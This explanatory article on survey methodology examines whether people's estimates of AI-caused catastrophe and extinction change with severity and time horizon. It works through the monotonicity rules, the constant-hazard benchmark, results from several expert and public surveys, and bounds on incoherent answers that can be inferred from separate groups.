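# Testing whether AI risk estimates respond to severity and time horizon: comparing groups, comparing answers from one person, and eliciting whole curves

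## What does it mean for a risk estimate to respond to severity and time?

An AI risk estimate is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence will cause some serious harm, such as the deaths of a million people or human extinction. Researchers collect these estimates from AI scientists, forecasters and the general public, and people then cite them in policy debates. Every estimate is for harm of a given severity within a given period. Researchers can change the severity or the period in the question and see whether the estimate changes.

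Suppose a respondent puts the probability that AI will cause human extinction by 2050 at 5%, and the probability that it will do so by 2100 also at 5%. The estimate stays the same even though the later date allows fifty more years for things to go wrong. The respondent may not have considered the date, or may believe that humanity will be out of danger by 2050, and the two answers alone don't show which.

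### Severity, horizon and nested events

Severity is the size of the harm described in a question. Some questions define it with a number. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise, extinction meant an event that cuts the human population below 5,000, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023). The research group AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers since 2016, and its *FAQ* on the surveys gives a less precise wording that covers "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The group concedes that this wording leaves unclear how much of the probability is for literal extinction.

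A horizon is the period within which an event must happen to count. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) distinguishes time-fixed events, which resolve at a scheduled moment, from time-varying events, which can happen at any point. An election is time-fixed and an AI catastrophe is time-varying, so a probability of AI catastrophe is incomplete without a horizon. PauseAI's *List of p(doom) values* collects public figures' probabilities of very bad outcomes from AI, with a warning that the horizon is often missing. Geoffrey Hinton's number, which is for extinction within thirty years if AI goes unregulated, appears near Vitalik Buterin's, which is for AI takeover. A similar collection, *Published p(doom) estimates, grouped by epistemic position*, includes the same warning. When two people on such a list give different numbers, they may disagree about AI, or they may only have answered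 different questions.

Two events are nested when the narrower one cannot happen without the broader one. Extinction by 2050 is nested within extinction by 2100, which is nested within at least one million deaths by 2100. Extinction by 2050 is therefore also nested within at least one million deaths by 2100, although the two differ in both severity and date. But extinction by 2100 and at least one million deaths by 2050 are not nested, because humanity could die out in 2080 with no earlier disaster, and a disaster in 2040 could kill a million people but leave most people alive. Events can also be nested by cause, as when one version of the AI Impacts question concerns extinction or disempowerment through human inability to control AI, which is narrower than the same outcome from AI advances in general.

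### Two rules for one person's answers

Nesting matters because of the extension rule, under which the probability of A cannot exceed that of B if A is a subset of B (Bar-Hillel and Neter, 2012, *How Alike Is It? versus How Likely Is It?*). B can happen with or without A, so its probability is the probability of A plus the probability of B without A, which cannot be negative.

Write P(s, T) for one person's probability that the harm reaches at least severity s by date T. The extension rule then gives two monotonicity rules, one for each setting:

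- Probability cannot fall as the horizon lengthens. If T₁ comes before T₂, then P(s, T₁) ≤ P(s, T₂).
- Probability cannot rise as the severity threshold rises. If s₂ is a larger harm than s₁, then P(s₂, T) ≤ P(s₁, T).

AI Impacts uses the horizon rule when it reasons that a 5% chance within 100 years presumably means at least a 5% chance over all time. A person's probabilities are coherent when together they break no rule of probability, including these two. Researchers can also ask for probabilities at more than two dates or levels of harm. One person's probabilities that the event has happened by each of many dates form a cumulative curve, which may rise or stay level but never fall. A severity ladder is a series of rising harm thresholds, each with a probability that harm reaches at least that level. These probabilities may only fall or stay level as the thresholds rise.

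With two nested events, a person's answers can show one of three patterns:

| Pattern | Extinction by 2050 | Extinction by 2100 | Left over for the years between | Coherent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive answer | 5% | 12% | 7% | Yes |
| Flat answer | 5% | 5% | 0% | Yes |
| Reversal | 5% | 3% | −2% | No |

The fourth column shows why a flat answer is coherent but surprising. Taken literally, a respondent who gives 5% for extinction by 2050 and 5% for extinction by 2100 sees no chance that AI wipes out humanity between those dates. Similarly, someone who gives 5% to at least one million deaths by 2100 and 5% to extinction by 2100 sees no chance of a catastrophe that kills at least a million people without causing extinction. Few people would make either claim unprompted, but a respondent who rounds to the nearest five percentage points may believe there is a small difference that the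 answers don't show.

Whatever someone believes about AI, extinction by 2050 cannot be more probable than extinction by 2100, because the probability of extinction between those dates would have to be negative. A person whose two estimates are reversed in this way has to change at least one of them.

If people state a number to express how worried they are, they may give the same number whatever severity or time horizon the question specifies. But giving the same number each time can also reflect a considered belief, for instance that any AI catastrophe would come early and be total.

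The suspicion that risk estimates express worry comes from research on money. Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade (1999), in *Economic Preferences or Attitude Expressions?*, argued that the sums people offer for public causes express an attitude more than a valuation. Their best-known example is a survey about migrating birds that drown in uncovered oil ponds. Separate groups read that 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds died each year, and said what they would pay for nets to prevent it. The average offers were $80, $78 and $88. The paper's explanation is that people pictured one exhausted bird soaked in oil and based their offers on how they felt about it, so the number of birds hardly affected the amount. Since the survey measured dollar amounts, not probabilities, it takes separate evidence to show that the same thing happens with AI risk. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities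 are too unreliable to inform policy*, suspect that it does, and interpret the tournament's figures as reflecting how much different groups of participants "fret about AI".

Yet some people's views about AI do imply nearly the same probability at every level of severity. A forum post, *quick polls on agi doom*, describes people who see the outcome of artificial general intelligence as binary, "extinction or bliss". They would think it very unlikely that this kind of AI would kill a million people and no more. If they gave equal probabilities for the two thresholds, they would be reporting what they believe, and a researcher would be wrong to mark the answer as careless.

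### The constant-hazard benchmark

The two rules limit the direction in which an answer may move, but not how far it moves. Changes from 5% to 5.1% and from 5% to 90% are both coherent. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, make the more general point that probability theory constrains how a person's probabilities relate to one another but does not determine the probability of an uncertain event.

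For horizon, though, there is a natural figure to compare an answer with. Hazard is the chance that an event happens in a given stretch of time, provided it has not happened already. The constant-hazard benchmark is the probability to expect at a longer horizon if that chance stayed the same from year to year:

P(T) = 1 − (1 − p)^(T/t)

Here p is the probability of the event over a shorter horizon of t years, and T is the length of the longer horizon in years. The chance of getting through the first t years without the event is 1 − p. The longer horizon contains T/t such periods, and the chances multiply, so the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − p)^(T/t). Subtracting this from one gives the probability that the event happens within T years.

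If the risk is 5% in each 50-year period, the chance of avoiding the event is 0.95 over 50 years and 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025 over 100 years, so the benchmark for 100 years is 9.75%. This is slightly less than 10% because the second period adds risk only if the event didn't happen in the first. Over 500 years, or ten periods, the benchmark is about 40%.

When a question gives a calendar date, the horizon runs from the day the question is asked. Someone who answers at the end of 2026 has 24 years until the end of 2050 and 74 until the end of 2100. The second horizon is about three times as long as the first, and a 5% risk by the end of 2050 corresponds to roughly 14.6% by the end of 2100.

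The same arithmetic applies to flood insurance. A "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any given year. According to USGS's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row*, a house on a 100-year floodplain has a 26% chance of flooding at least once during a 30-year mortgage. The philosophy paper *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) uses the formula to connect period risk, the risk of catastrophe in each century, with cumulative risk, the risk of at least one catastrophe over many centuries.

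The same calculation can convert a long-horizon risk into a short-horizon one. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* converts the tournament's forecasts of extinction from engineered pathogens into yearly risks, assuming that the risk is zero before a dangerous period begins and constant once it does. The yearly risk during that period is 0.00016% based on the forecasts of superforecasters (people with a strong forecasting record) and 0.02286% based on those of experts in the subject.

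Over short periods, scaling a probability in proportion to time gives nearly the same answer as the constant-hazard formula. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (2026) includes instructions for an AI forecasting agent, with the advice that a 40% probability within 12 months might correspond to 10% within 3 months. That 10% is the proportional figure, and the constant-hazard figure is 12%. Over longer periods, proportional scaling can give impossible probabilities. It would turn 40% within one year into 120% within three, where the constant-hazard formula gives 78%.

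The benchmark is a point of comparison, and a person's estimates can fall far above or below it and still be coherent, most obviously because hazards change. Even for floods, USGS notes that land use and long-term climate patterns can alter which flood counts as the 100-year one. Someone who expects AI to become more dangerous as systems become more capable should give an estimate above 9.75% for 100 years.

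Someone else may expect the danger to pass. Philosophers call this the time of perils hypothesis: existential risk is high now but will drop to a low level if humanity survives the dangerous period. Suppose the risk is 5% over the first 50 years and 0.1% in every 50 years after that. The cumulative probability is 5.1% at 100 years and 5.9% at 500. On a form that takes whole percentages, this person would write 5% for both 50 and 100 years, even after thinking carefully about the time horizon. Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the hypothesis lacks good support. He may be right, but that dispute is about the world, and a respondent who accepts the hypothesis has made no error in probability.

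Uncertainty about the hazard also makes answers fall below the benchmark, even if the respondent is sure that the hazard never changes. Suppose a respondent thinks it equally likely that the risk is 10% in every 50 years or that there is no risk. Their probability is then 5% for 50 years and 9.5% for 100 years, which is slightly below the benchmark. For 500 years it is about 33%, well below the benchmark of 40%. In the extreme case, a respondent thinks there is a 5% chance that AI is certain to destroy humanity within 50 years and a 95% chance that it never will. Their answer is 5% for every horizon of 50 years or more.

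### Between-group and within-person comparisons

Researchers can test whether risk estimates respond to severity or time horizon in two basic ways. In a between-group comparison, they randomly assign each person one version of a question and compare the groups' answers. AI Impacts does this with three versions of its extinction question, one of which adds "within the next 100 years"; in 2023 the median answer to each version was either 5% or 10%. In a within-person comparison, the same person answers several versions. A survey that gives everyone several versions in random order allows both, because researchers can make a between-group comparison using only each person's first answer (a first-answer comparison).

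Only the within-person comparison collects two answers from the same person. *The Experimentalist Looks Within* (List, 2025) explains why this matters for experiments in general. A between-group design shows two separate distributions of answers and the gap between their averages, but not how any individual's answer would have changed. A within-person design, if its assumptions hold, also shows how answers to one version pair with answers to the other.

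Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how many seven-letter words ending in "ing" they would expect in four pages of a novel, and another group how many seven-letter words with "n" in the sixth place. Every word of the first kind is also of the second, so the second estimate should be at least as high. The median estimates were instead 13.4 for the first kind and 4.7 for the second, which Tversky and Kahneman attributed to how easily "ing" words come to mind. No participant gave both numbers, so none of them contradicted themselves. A finding of no difference between groups is even harder to interpret, because groups asked about different dates can give the same typical answer even when every member is coherent and sensitive to the date.

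Asking one person both questions closes that gap, but seeing both may affect the answers. Kahneman and colleagues point out that when a quantity varies from one question to the next, people notice it and gain a standard for judging it as high or low. A respondent who sees 2050 and then 2100 may therefore attend to the date more than someone who sees 2100 alone. How much more depends partly on the layout. Tversky and Kahneman distinguish tests that leave people to notice that one event includes another from tests that make this plain.

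## What have AI risk surveys found when they changed the severity or the horizon?

Five surveys, run between 2018 and 2026, asked about catastrophe at more than one horizon or more than one level of severity. Four seem to have asked the same people the different versions, and the typical answers moved in the direction that the two monotonicity rules require. The fifth, the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, gave each version to a separate group. Its median answer was 5% both for a question about the next century and for the same question with no time limit.

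### Three questions for three groups of AI researchers

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the October 2023 AI Impacts survey of 2,778 researchers who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues, 15% of those contacted. Each researcher received one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of human extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. The first gave "future AI advances" as the cause and set no time limit. The second gave "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" as the cause, also with no time limit. The third repeated the first and added "within the next 100 years".

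| Cause in the question | Time limit | Respondents | Mean | Median | Gave 10% or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control AI | None | 661 | 19.4% | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances | 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% | 41% |

Comparing the first and third rows tests the effect of the horizon. Their medians are equal, and their means differ by 1.8 percentage points, which could be chance because the 95% interval, based on the group sizes and the spread of answers, is roughly −0.3 to 3.9 points. But the share of people who gave at least 10% was about six points lower with the 100-year limit, with an interval of roughly 1 to 10 points, so the limit probably did lower some answers. The median can stay the same despite a shift like this when many people choose round numbers, because the middle answer remains 5% until enough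 people have moved past it.

The 100-year limit is also a weak test. It excludes only catastrophes after 2123, and the same researchers' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that unaided machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. Someone who expects such machines that soon may reasonably place nearly all the danger within the century, and someone given no time limit may assume one of about 100 years. The constant-hazard benchmark doesn't help here, because any constant risk, however small, approaches certainty over an endless horizon.

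The second row is harder to explain, because the second question describes a narrower event than the first but drew higher answers. The 2022 round had the same pattern, with medians of 10% for loss of control (162 people) and 5% for AI advances in general (149 people). Perhaps naming a specific route to disaster makes the disaster easier to imagine, much as "ing" made words easier to think of in Tversky and Kahneman's word-counting experiment. As in that experiment, no individual contradicted themselves.

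AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, but in October 2025 it still described those results as "coming soon". The 2023 figures remain the latest available.

### A second answer from the same researchers

Before the extinction question, all the researchers received one about the long-run impact on humanity of high-level machine intelligence, meaning machines that outperform human workers at every task. They were asked to assume that such machines will exist at some point and to divide 100% among five kinds of impact, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Among 2,704 respondents, the median probability for "extremely bad" was 5% and the mean was 9%, and 38% gave it at least 10%.

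Almost everyone answered both questions, so the survey contains a partial within-person comparison. Grace and colleagues note that the medians are close, and suggest that most people who put probability on "extremely bad" had extinction or permanent disempowerment in mind. The means are further apart, at 9% for "extremely bad" and 14.4% to 19.4% for the three extinction questions. This is surprising because "extremely bad" can include less severe outcomes, which should make its probability higher, and the question assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist, which should usually raise it further.

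This does not prove that anyone was incoherent, because only one of the questions assumes that high-level machine intelligence will exist. Suppose a researcher gives an 80% chance that it will ever exist, and a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if it does. Together, these answers imply an 8% risk from high-level machine intelligence. If the same researcher then gives 15% for extinction or disempowerment from AI advances, the other seven percentage points must come from the 20% of cases in which high-level machine intelligence never exists, so the risk in those cases would have to be 35%. This view is strange but possible, for instance if weaker AI might destroy humanity first.

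The question format may explain more of the gap than any such belief. People who have to divide 100% among five outcomes must leave some probability for the good ones, which they don't have to do when asked only about extinction. The questions were also asked in a fixed order, so the effect of the wording can't be separated from the effect of answering one question after the other.

The survey also provides evidence on whether individuals answer consistently, though about AI milestones rather than catastrophe. Many of the AI researchers surveyed gave, in a single question, the probability that AI would reach a milestone by each of three dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. In total, 196 people, or about 7% of the sample, gave at least one set of probabilities that fell as the date moved later. Grace and colleagues treated these answers as errors and removed them. Seven of the 196 also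 gave probabilities that added up to 100%, as if the dates were competing alternatives.

### Several dates for the same people

The clearest test of horizon on the general public was about extinction from any cause. In July 2018, 395 people in the United States, recruited through Amazon's online work marketplace, Mechanical Turk, estimated the percentage chance that humans would go extinct within 50, 100 and 500 years. Some people's question said "be wiped out" instead of "go extinct", which made no significant difference. Everyone answered for all three horizons in random order, so it would also be possible to compare groups using only each person's first answer.

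| Horizon | Median | Benchmark based on the 50-year median | Mean | Answered 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 years | 1% | – | 8% | 34% |
| 100 years | 5% | 2.0% | 16% | 20% |
| 500 years | 20% | 9.6% | 29% | 7% |

The medians rose more than twice as far as the constant-hazard benchmark. If every participant had followed the benchmark exactly, the medians would have matched it too, because the calculation keeps people in the same order. Taken as one person's view, the medians imply a 1% risk in the first 50 years, about 4% in the next 50, and about 2% in each 50 years after that. Rounding accounts for some of the gap between the medians and the benchmark. Few people typed anything between 0% and 1%, so an answer of 1% for 50 years could stand for a range of beliefs. But even a true median of 1.4% would give a benchmark of only 2.8% for 100 years.

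The means give a different but misleading impression, because the benchmark does not apply to an average of people who disagree. A constant hazard that produces 8% over 50 years would produce 57% over 500, and the mean answer for 500 years was 29%. But suppose half of a group sees no risk and the other half sees a 16% risk in every 50 years. The group's mean would be 8% for 50 years and 41% for 500, even though every member followed the benchmark.

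Rethink Priorities (2023), a research organisation, polled 2,444 US adults online in April 2023 about extinction from AI specifically, and adjusted the results to represent the US population. An estimated 9% of adults thought that AI was at least "moderately likely" to cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% thought so for 50 years. The same people seem to have answered both versions, though Rethink Priorities doesn't say so outright. It writes that it asked respondents "two versions" of the question, and it calculated correlations among the poll's AI questions, which requires people who answered more than one of them.

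These percentages are shares of people, so the constant-hazard benchmark doesn't apply to them. If the same people answered both versions and nobody's answer fell, 13% of adults moved from "slightly likely" or below at 10 years to "moderately likely" or above at 50. The other 87% stayed on the same side of that line, though some of them may have moved from "not at all likely" to "slightly likely".

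Rethink Priorities also compares its results with an earlier YouGov poll that set no time limit. In that poll, 17% of people called extinction from AI "very likely" and 27% called it "somewhat likely", 44% in all. The lack of a deadline may have raised the total, as Rethink Priorities suggests. But the polls also offered different answer options, and YouGov's "somewhat likely" may be easier to agree with than Rethink Priorities' "moderately likely".

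The most recent evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly collects forecasts about AI. It had 339 experts from industry, academia and policy when it was introduced (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). In the panel's ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, experts, superforecasters and members of the public estimated the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe in each of two scenarios. A catastrophe meant that more than a tenth of the people alive at the start of a five-year period died within it. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks.

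The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' medians. The benchmarks below start from the 2030 median, with time measured from June 2026 to the end of each year.

| Catastrophe by | Slow progress: median | Slow progress: benchmark | Rapid progress: median | Rapid progress: benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | – | 1% | – |
| 2050 | 1% | 0.4% | 5% | 5.2% |
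| 2100 | 2% | 1.3% | 10% | 15% |

In both scenarios, the estimates are higher for each later date. Under slow progress they rise faster than the benchmark, which makes sense if the most dangerous systems arrive after 2030. Under rapid progress they stay close to the benchmark until 2050 and then fall below it. In each scenario, the medians imply about as much risk in the 50 years after 2050 as in the 25 years before it, so the yearly risk roughly halves after 2050. This resembles a mild form of the time of perils hypothesis. But the medians at different dates may come from different experts, so a curve through them need not match any one expert's view.

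The experts' estimates also differed between the scenarios. The Forecasting Research Institute says rapid progress raises the risk roughly fivefold. That is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the ratio is more than twelve. The institute's summary doesn't specify whether each expert answered for both scenarios. Each respondent did estimate both AI-caused catastrophe and catastrophe from any cause, since the institute calculated a ratio for each person. For 2100 under rapid progress, the medians were 10% for AI and 15% for any cause, which is the order the extension rule requires.

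### Catastrophe and extinction

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament is the most direct test of severity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the tournament ran from June to October 2022 and included superforecasters and experts on subjects related to existential risk. The same participants forecast both an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years and human extinction caused by AI. They gave probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100, and the medians for both outcomes rose with each later date.

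The median superforecaster gave a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI. The median AI expert gave 12% and 3%. The median for extinction was therefore about a sixth of the median for catastrophe among superforecasters and a quarter among AI experts. Both groups seem to have believed that most AI catastrophes would not cause extinction, though they disagreed widely about how likely a catastrophe is.

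The extinction figures are imprecise. The 2025 journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues) quotes 95% intervals of 0.10% to 0.75% for the superforecasters' median and 0.49% to 10% for the AI experts' median. The expert interval is wide because the sample was small. The participants included 59 specialists in AI, nuclear and biological risk, compared with 88 superforecasters. The specialists in nuclear and biological risk gave a median of 2% for extinction from AI, and a further 15 experts on existential risk in general gave 4.75%.

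The 2026 panel covered a much wider range of severity. Its questions covered both a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity and an AI-driven event that causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. Respondents also estimated when the smaller event would happen. The median expert gave it a 62% probability, compared with 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public. For the larger catastrophe by 2050, the experts' medians were 1% under slow progress and 5% under rapid progress. The question about the smaller event did not specify a scenario, but that could hardly explain so large a difference.

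A large gap between the two answers was to be expected, since 10% of humanity is more than 800 million people. The forecasters' written reasons are better evidence that they considered the threshold itself. They disagreed about how likely a catastrophe was to reach 10% of the population, and some expected smaller disasters to prompt protective measures before the toll rose that high. Someone who reasons this way has a reason to answer differently if the threshold moves from 10% to 1%.

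### Do flat results come mainly from separate groups?

The table brings the main comparisons together.

| Survey | What varied | Who saw what | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2023: AI researchers | Horizon: none or 100 years | Separate random groups | Medians 5% and 5%; means 16.2% and 14.4% |
| AI Impacts, 2023: AI researchers | Cause: AI advances or loss of control | Separate random groups | Medians 5% and 10%, with the narrower event higher |
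| Mechanical Turk, 2018: US public, any cause | Horizon: 50, 100 or 500 years | Same people, random order | Medians 1%, 5% and 20% |
| Rethink Priorities, 2023: US public | Horizon: 10 or 50 years | Apparently the same people | 9% and 22% thought extinction at least moderately likely |
| Persuasion tournament, 2022: AI experts | Severity: catastrophe or extinction by 2100 | Same people | Medians 12% and 3% |
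| Expert AI panel, 2026: experts, rapid progress | Horizon: 2030, 2050 or 2100 | Apparently the same people | Medians 1%, 5% and 10% |

For horizon, the only pair of medians that stayed flat comes from separate groups, while estimates rose clearly in every comparison that seems to use the same people. We would expect this pattern if people pay more attention to a date when they see it next to other dates. But the separate-group evidence on horizon comes from one pair of questions in one survey, which differs from the others in several ways besides its design.

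AI Impacts differs from the other surveys most in the horizons it compared. The others compared one deadline with another at least twice as far away. AI Impacts compared a 100-year deadline with no deadline, and people who expect the danger to come this century have little reason to answer those two questions differently. If it had asked separate groups about 10 and 100 years, the medians might well have differed.

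Differences in who was surveyed are a less convincing explanation. The tournament and the panel relied on practised forecasters and specialists, who had time to think and wrote down their reasons, so one might expect their answers to respond to the date. The Mechanical Turk participants lacked these advantages, and many commented that they had rarely or never thought about human extinction, yet their answers responded strongly to it. AI researchers can evidently take the horizon into account too, at least when they see two dates and the subject is technological progress. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, about 300 researchers estimated the probability of explosive technological progress after high-level machine intelligence arrives. The median was 20% for two years afterwards and 80% for 30 years. For AI vastly better than humans at all professions, the medians were 10% and 60%. Almost the same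 number of people answered for each date (298 and 297 for explosive progress), which suggests that the same people answered for both.

The results also depend on the statistic used. Rethink Priorities reported the share of people above a threshold, and by that measure the AI Impacts result also changes with the horizon, since 47% of researchers gave an estimate of at least 10% without a time limit and 41% with one. The form of the answer can have a far larger effect than any of these differences in horizon. Grace and colleagues cite a follow-up to the tournament in which college graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude, depending on how the researchers asked. Comparing surveys that use typed percentages, verbal labels and detailed forecasts is therefore a poor way to judge how much of the contrast comes from who saw which question.

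The surveys provide even less evidence about severity. AI Impacts varied the cause and the time limit between its groups but never the size of the harm, so all the evidence that people distinguish catastrophe from extinction comes from forecasters who answered both questions. That evidence doesn't show what those forecasters would have said about extinction if they hadn't also been asked about a catastrophe that most of humanity survives.

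## Why can two groups give the same answer when nobody is incoherent?

The flat medians in the AI Impacts survey came from separate groups, and so did the best-known example in forecasting research of estimates that barely change with the time horizon. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, recruited thousands of volunteers to predict world events in tournaments sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. The team asked one random group how likely Bashar al-Assad's government in Syria was to fall within three months, and another group how likely it was to fall within six. Ordinary forecasters gave 40% for three months and 41% for six, while superforecasters gave 15% and 24%.

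Tetlock and Dan Gardner report these figures in their book *Superforecasting* (2015). Daniel Kahneman had predicted that the deadline would make no difference, because people would avoid the hard question of how much could happen in the time allowed and instead weigh the arguments for and against the government's fall. The ordinary forecasters' answers fitted this prediction, but the superforecasters' answers surprised him.

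*Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports the research behind the book and gives task-specific skills as one of four explanations for superforecasters' accuracy. In its other tests of this kind, ordinary forecasters responded to the change in the question, though less than they should have, so the Assad figures are unusually extreme. *How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) calls this skill scope sensitivity, "the calibration of probabilities across regional, temporal, and quantitative dimensions".

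The book gives the deadlines in the Assad question as three and six months, but Tetlock (2015), in *Edge Master Class 2015*, gives them as six and twelve. The constant-hazard benchmark is the same either way, because the longer period is twice the shorter one. The superforecasters gave 15% for the shorter period, which makes the benchmark for the longer one about 28%, close to their answer of 24%. The ordinary forecasters gave 40%, which makes it 64%, far above their answer of 41%.

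One person could hold both 40% and 41% without breaking any rule. Together, they imply that if the government survived the shorter period, it would have only a 1.7% chance of falling in the rest of the longer one. Someone who expected a single decisive battle within weeks might believe that, but it would be odd if most forecasters did.

The outcome doesn't show whether anyone considered the deadline. Assad stayed in power until December 2024, when the Good Judgment Open question *When will Bashar Al-Assad flee Syria or cease to be its president?* closed (rjfmgy, 2024). The superforecasters' lower numbers were therefore more accurate, but someone who ignored the deadline and answered 2% to both questions would have done better still.

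Forecasters were also not randomly assigned to the ordinary and superforecaster groups. Each year the project chose its superforecasters from the most accurate 2% of participants and put them in elite teams. Mellers and colleagues report that superforecasters also made finer distinctions on the probability scale. This could account for part of the contrast between the groups, since a forecaster who answers only in multiples of ten cannot report a rise of three points.

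### What do 40% and 41% prove about one forecaster?

Tetlock and Gardner conclude from Mellers's studies that "the vast majority of forecasters were scope insensitive". This is a claim about individuals, but no forecaster answered both versions of the Assad question. Whether the claim follows from the figures depends on what kind of average they are and whether the forecasters were coherent.

Suppose that 40% and 41% are means. The difference between two means equals the average change that individuals would make if they answered both questions, so forecasters would have added one percentage point on average for the longer deadline. Perhaps nearly everyone would have given the same answer twice. The average would also be one point if half the forecasters had gone up by 20 points and the other half had gone down by 18. Every forecaster would then have responded to the deadline, but half would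 have been incoherent, because a longer deadline can't make the event less likely.

If every forecaster was coherent, nobody's estimate fell, so large rises must have been rare. At most one forecaster in ten could have had a rise of ten points or more, because those rises alone would account for the whole average change. So if the figures are means, it follows that most forecasters barely responded. If the figures are medians, that doesn't follow, even if every forecaster was coherent.

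Mellers and colleagues distinguish coherence from discrimination, which means judging different cases differently. The Assad experiment measures discrimination, and only for whole groups. In their 2017 paper, they measured coherence with other tasks, such as working out the probability that a woman has breast cancer after a positive mammogram. Superforecasters did at least as well as ordinary forecasters and undergraduates across the paper's tests, but none of the coherence tasks involved nested events.

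### The same two lists from different people

Suppose five people each estimate the probability of extinction by 2050 and by 2100, and the answers to both questions are 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 20%. The table shows two ways individual answers could produce these group figures.

| Person | Extinction by 2050 | Extinction by 2100, if everyone repeats their answer | Extinction by 2100, if the answers pair differently |
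|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 1% | 20% |
| B | 2% | 2% | 1% |
| C | 5% | 5% | 2% |
| D | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| E | 20% | 20% | 10% |

If everyone repeats their answer, all five people are flat and nobody is incoherent. With the other pairing, B, C, D and E are all incoherent, and A thinks extinction is twenty times as likely by 2100 as by 2050. The two columns for 2100 contain the same five numbers, so they have the same mean, median and spread. A researcher who put each question to a separate group would see only the lists of answers, and no statistical test on them could distinguish the two situations.

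There are 120 ways to pair the two lists. One of them produces no reversals, 26 produce one, 66 produce two, 26 produce three, and one produces four. People don't pair their answers at random, so these counts are not probabilities. A person who is pessimistic about 2050 is probably pessimistic about 2100 too, which makes the pairing with four reversals very unlikely. But the group data can't confirm that assumption.

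Medians can hide a good deal of sensitivity as well. Here are five other people, all of them coherent:

| Person | Extinction by 2050 | Extinction by 2100 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 0% | 2% | 2 |
| G | 1% | 4% | 3 |
| H | 5% | 5% | 0 |
| I | 6% | 20% | 14 |
| J | 8% | 40% | 32 |
| **Median** | **5%** | **5%** | **3** |
| **Mean** | **4%** | **14.2%** | **10.2** |

Four of the five people give different estimates for the two dates, yet the medians for the two dates are equal. The median change is three points, but subtracting one median from the other gives zero. Subtracting the means does give the average change, which is 14.2 minus 4, or 10.2 points. However, a few people can dominate a mean, as J does here.

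If all five had given a higher answer for 2100, the median would have risen too. Equal medians therefore mean that at least one person's answer stayed the same or fell.

### How much can two lists prove?

Whole distributions contain more information than medians or means, and a general result gives the most that researchers can learn from them about reversals. Let N be the answer a person would give about the narrower event, and B the answer the same person would give about the broader one. Let F_N(x) be the share of people whose N is x or lower, and F_B(x) the share whose B is x or lower. These are cumulative distributions of answers across people, not one person's cumulative curve over time.

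Everyone can be coherent exactly when F_B(x) ≤ F_N(x) at every x. That is, for every x, the share of answers at or below x must be at least as large for the narrower event as for the broader one.

The condition is necessary because, if everyone is coherent, N ≤ B for each person. Anyone whose B is 5% or lower then also has an N of 5% or lower, so the share of people with N at or below 5% is at least as large as the share with B at or below 5%. The same holds at any other value of x.

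The condition is sufficient because we can build a coherent pairing by sorting both lists from lowest to highest and matching answers by position, the lowest N with the lowest B and so on. If the B in position k is x, then at least k people have a B of x or lower, so by the condition at least k people have an N of x or lower. The N in position k is therefore no higher than x, which makes that pair coherent. This holds for every k, so the whole pairing is coherent.

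If the condition fails, some people must be reversed, and the size of the failure gives a minimum:

share reversed ≥ the largest value of F_B(x) − F_N(x)

The proof works for any x. A share F_B(x) of people have a B of x or lower. At most F_N(x) of people have both a B and an N of x or lower, so at least F_B(x) − F_N(x) must have a B of x or lower but an N above x. These people give the narrower event the higher probability.

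This applies to an example in Tetlock's master class. Half the audience judges the probability of a flood in North America that kills at least 1,000 people in the next thirty years. The other half judges the probability of such a flood caused by an earthquake breaking a dam. Suppose that 70% of people would answer 10% or less for a flood from any cause, but only 45% would answer 10% or less for the dam flood. It follows that at least 25% of people would give the dam flood a higher probability than a flood from any cause, even though nobody has answered both questions.

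No one can prove a higher minimum from the same two lists, because some pairing always reaches this one. If the largest gap is d people, we can pair the lowest N with the B in position d + 1, the next N with the B in position d + 2, and so on. These pairs are all coherent, by the same argument about positions as before. Only the d people left over, who combine the highest Ns with the lowest Bs, can be reversed.

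There is a matching maximum. Write F_B(x−) for the share of people whose B is strictly below x. Among the F_N(x) of people with an N of x or lower, at most F_B(x−) can have a B below x. The rest have N ≤ x ≤ B and are coherent, which gives:

share reversed ≤ 1 − the largest value of F_N(x) − F_B(x−)

When the two distributions are identical, the maximum share of people whose answers could be reversed is one minus the share who gave the most common answer. In the first five-person example, each answer was given by one fifth of the group, so up to four fifths could be reversed. In a survey where the most common answer to each question is 5%, given by a quarter of people, up to three quarters could be reversed.

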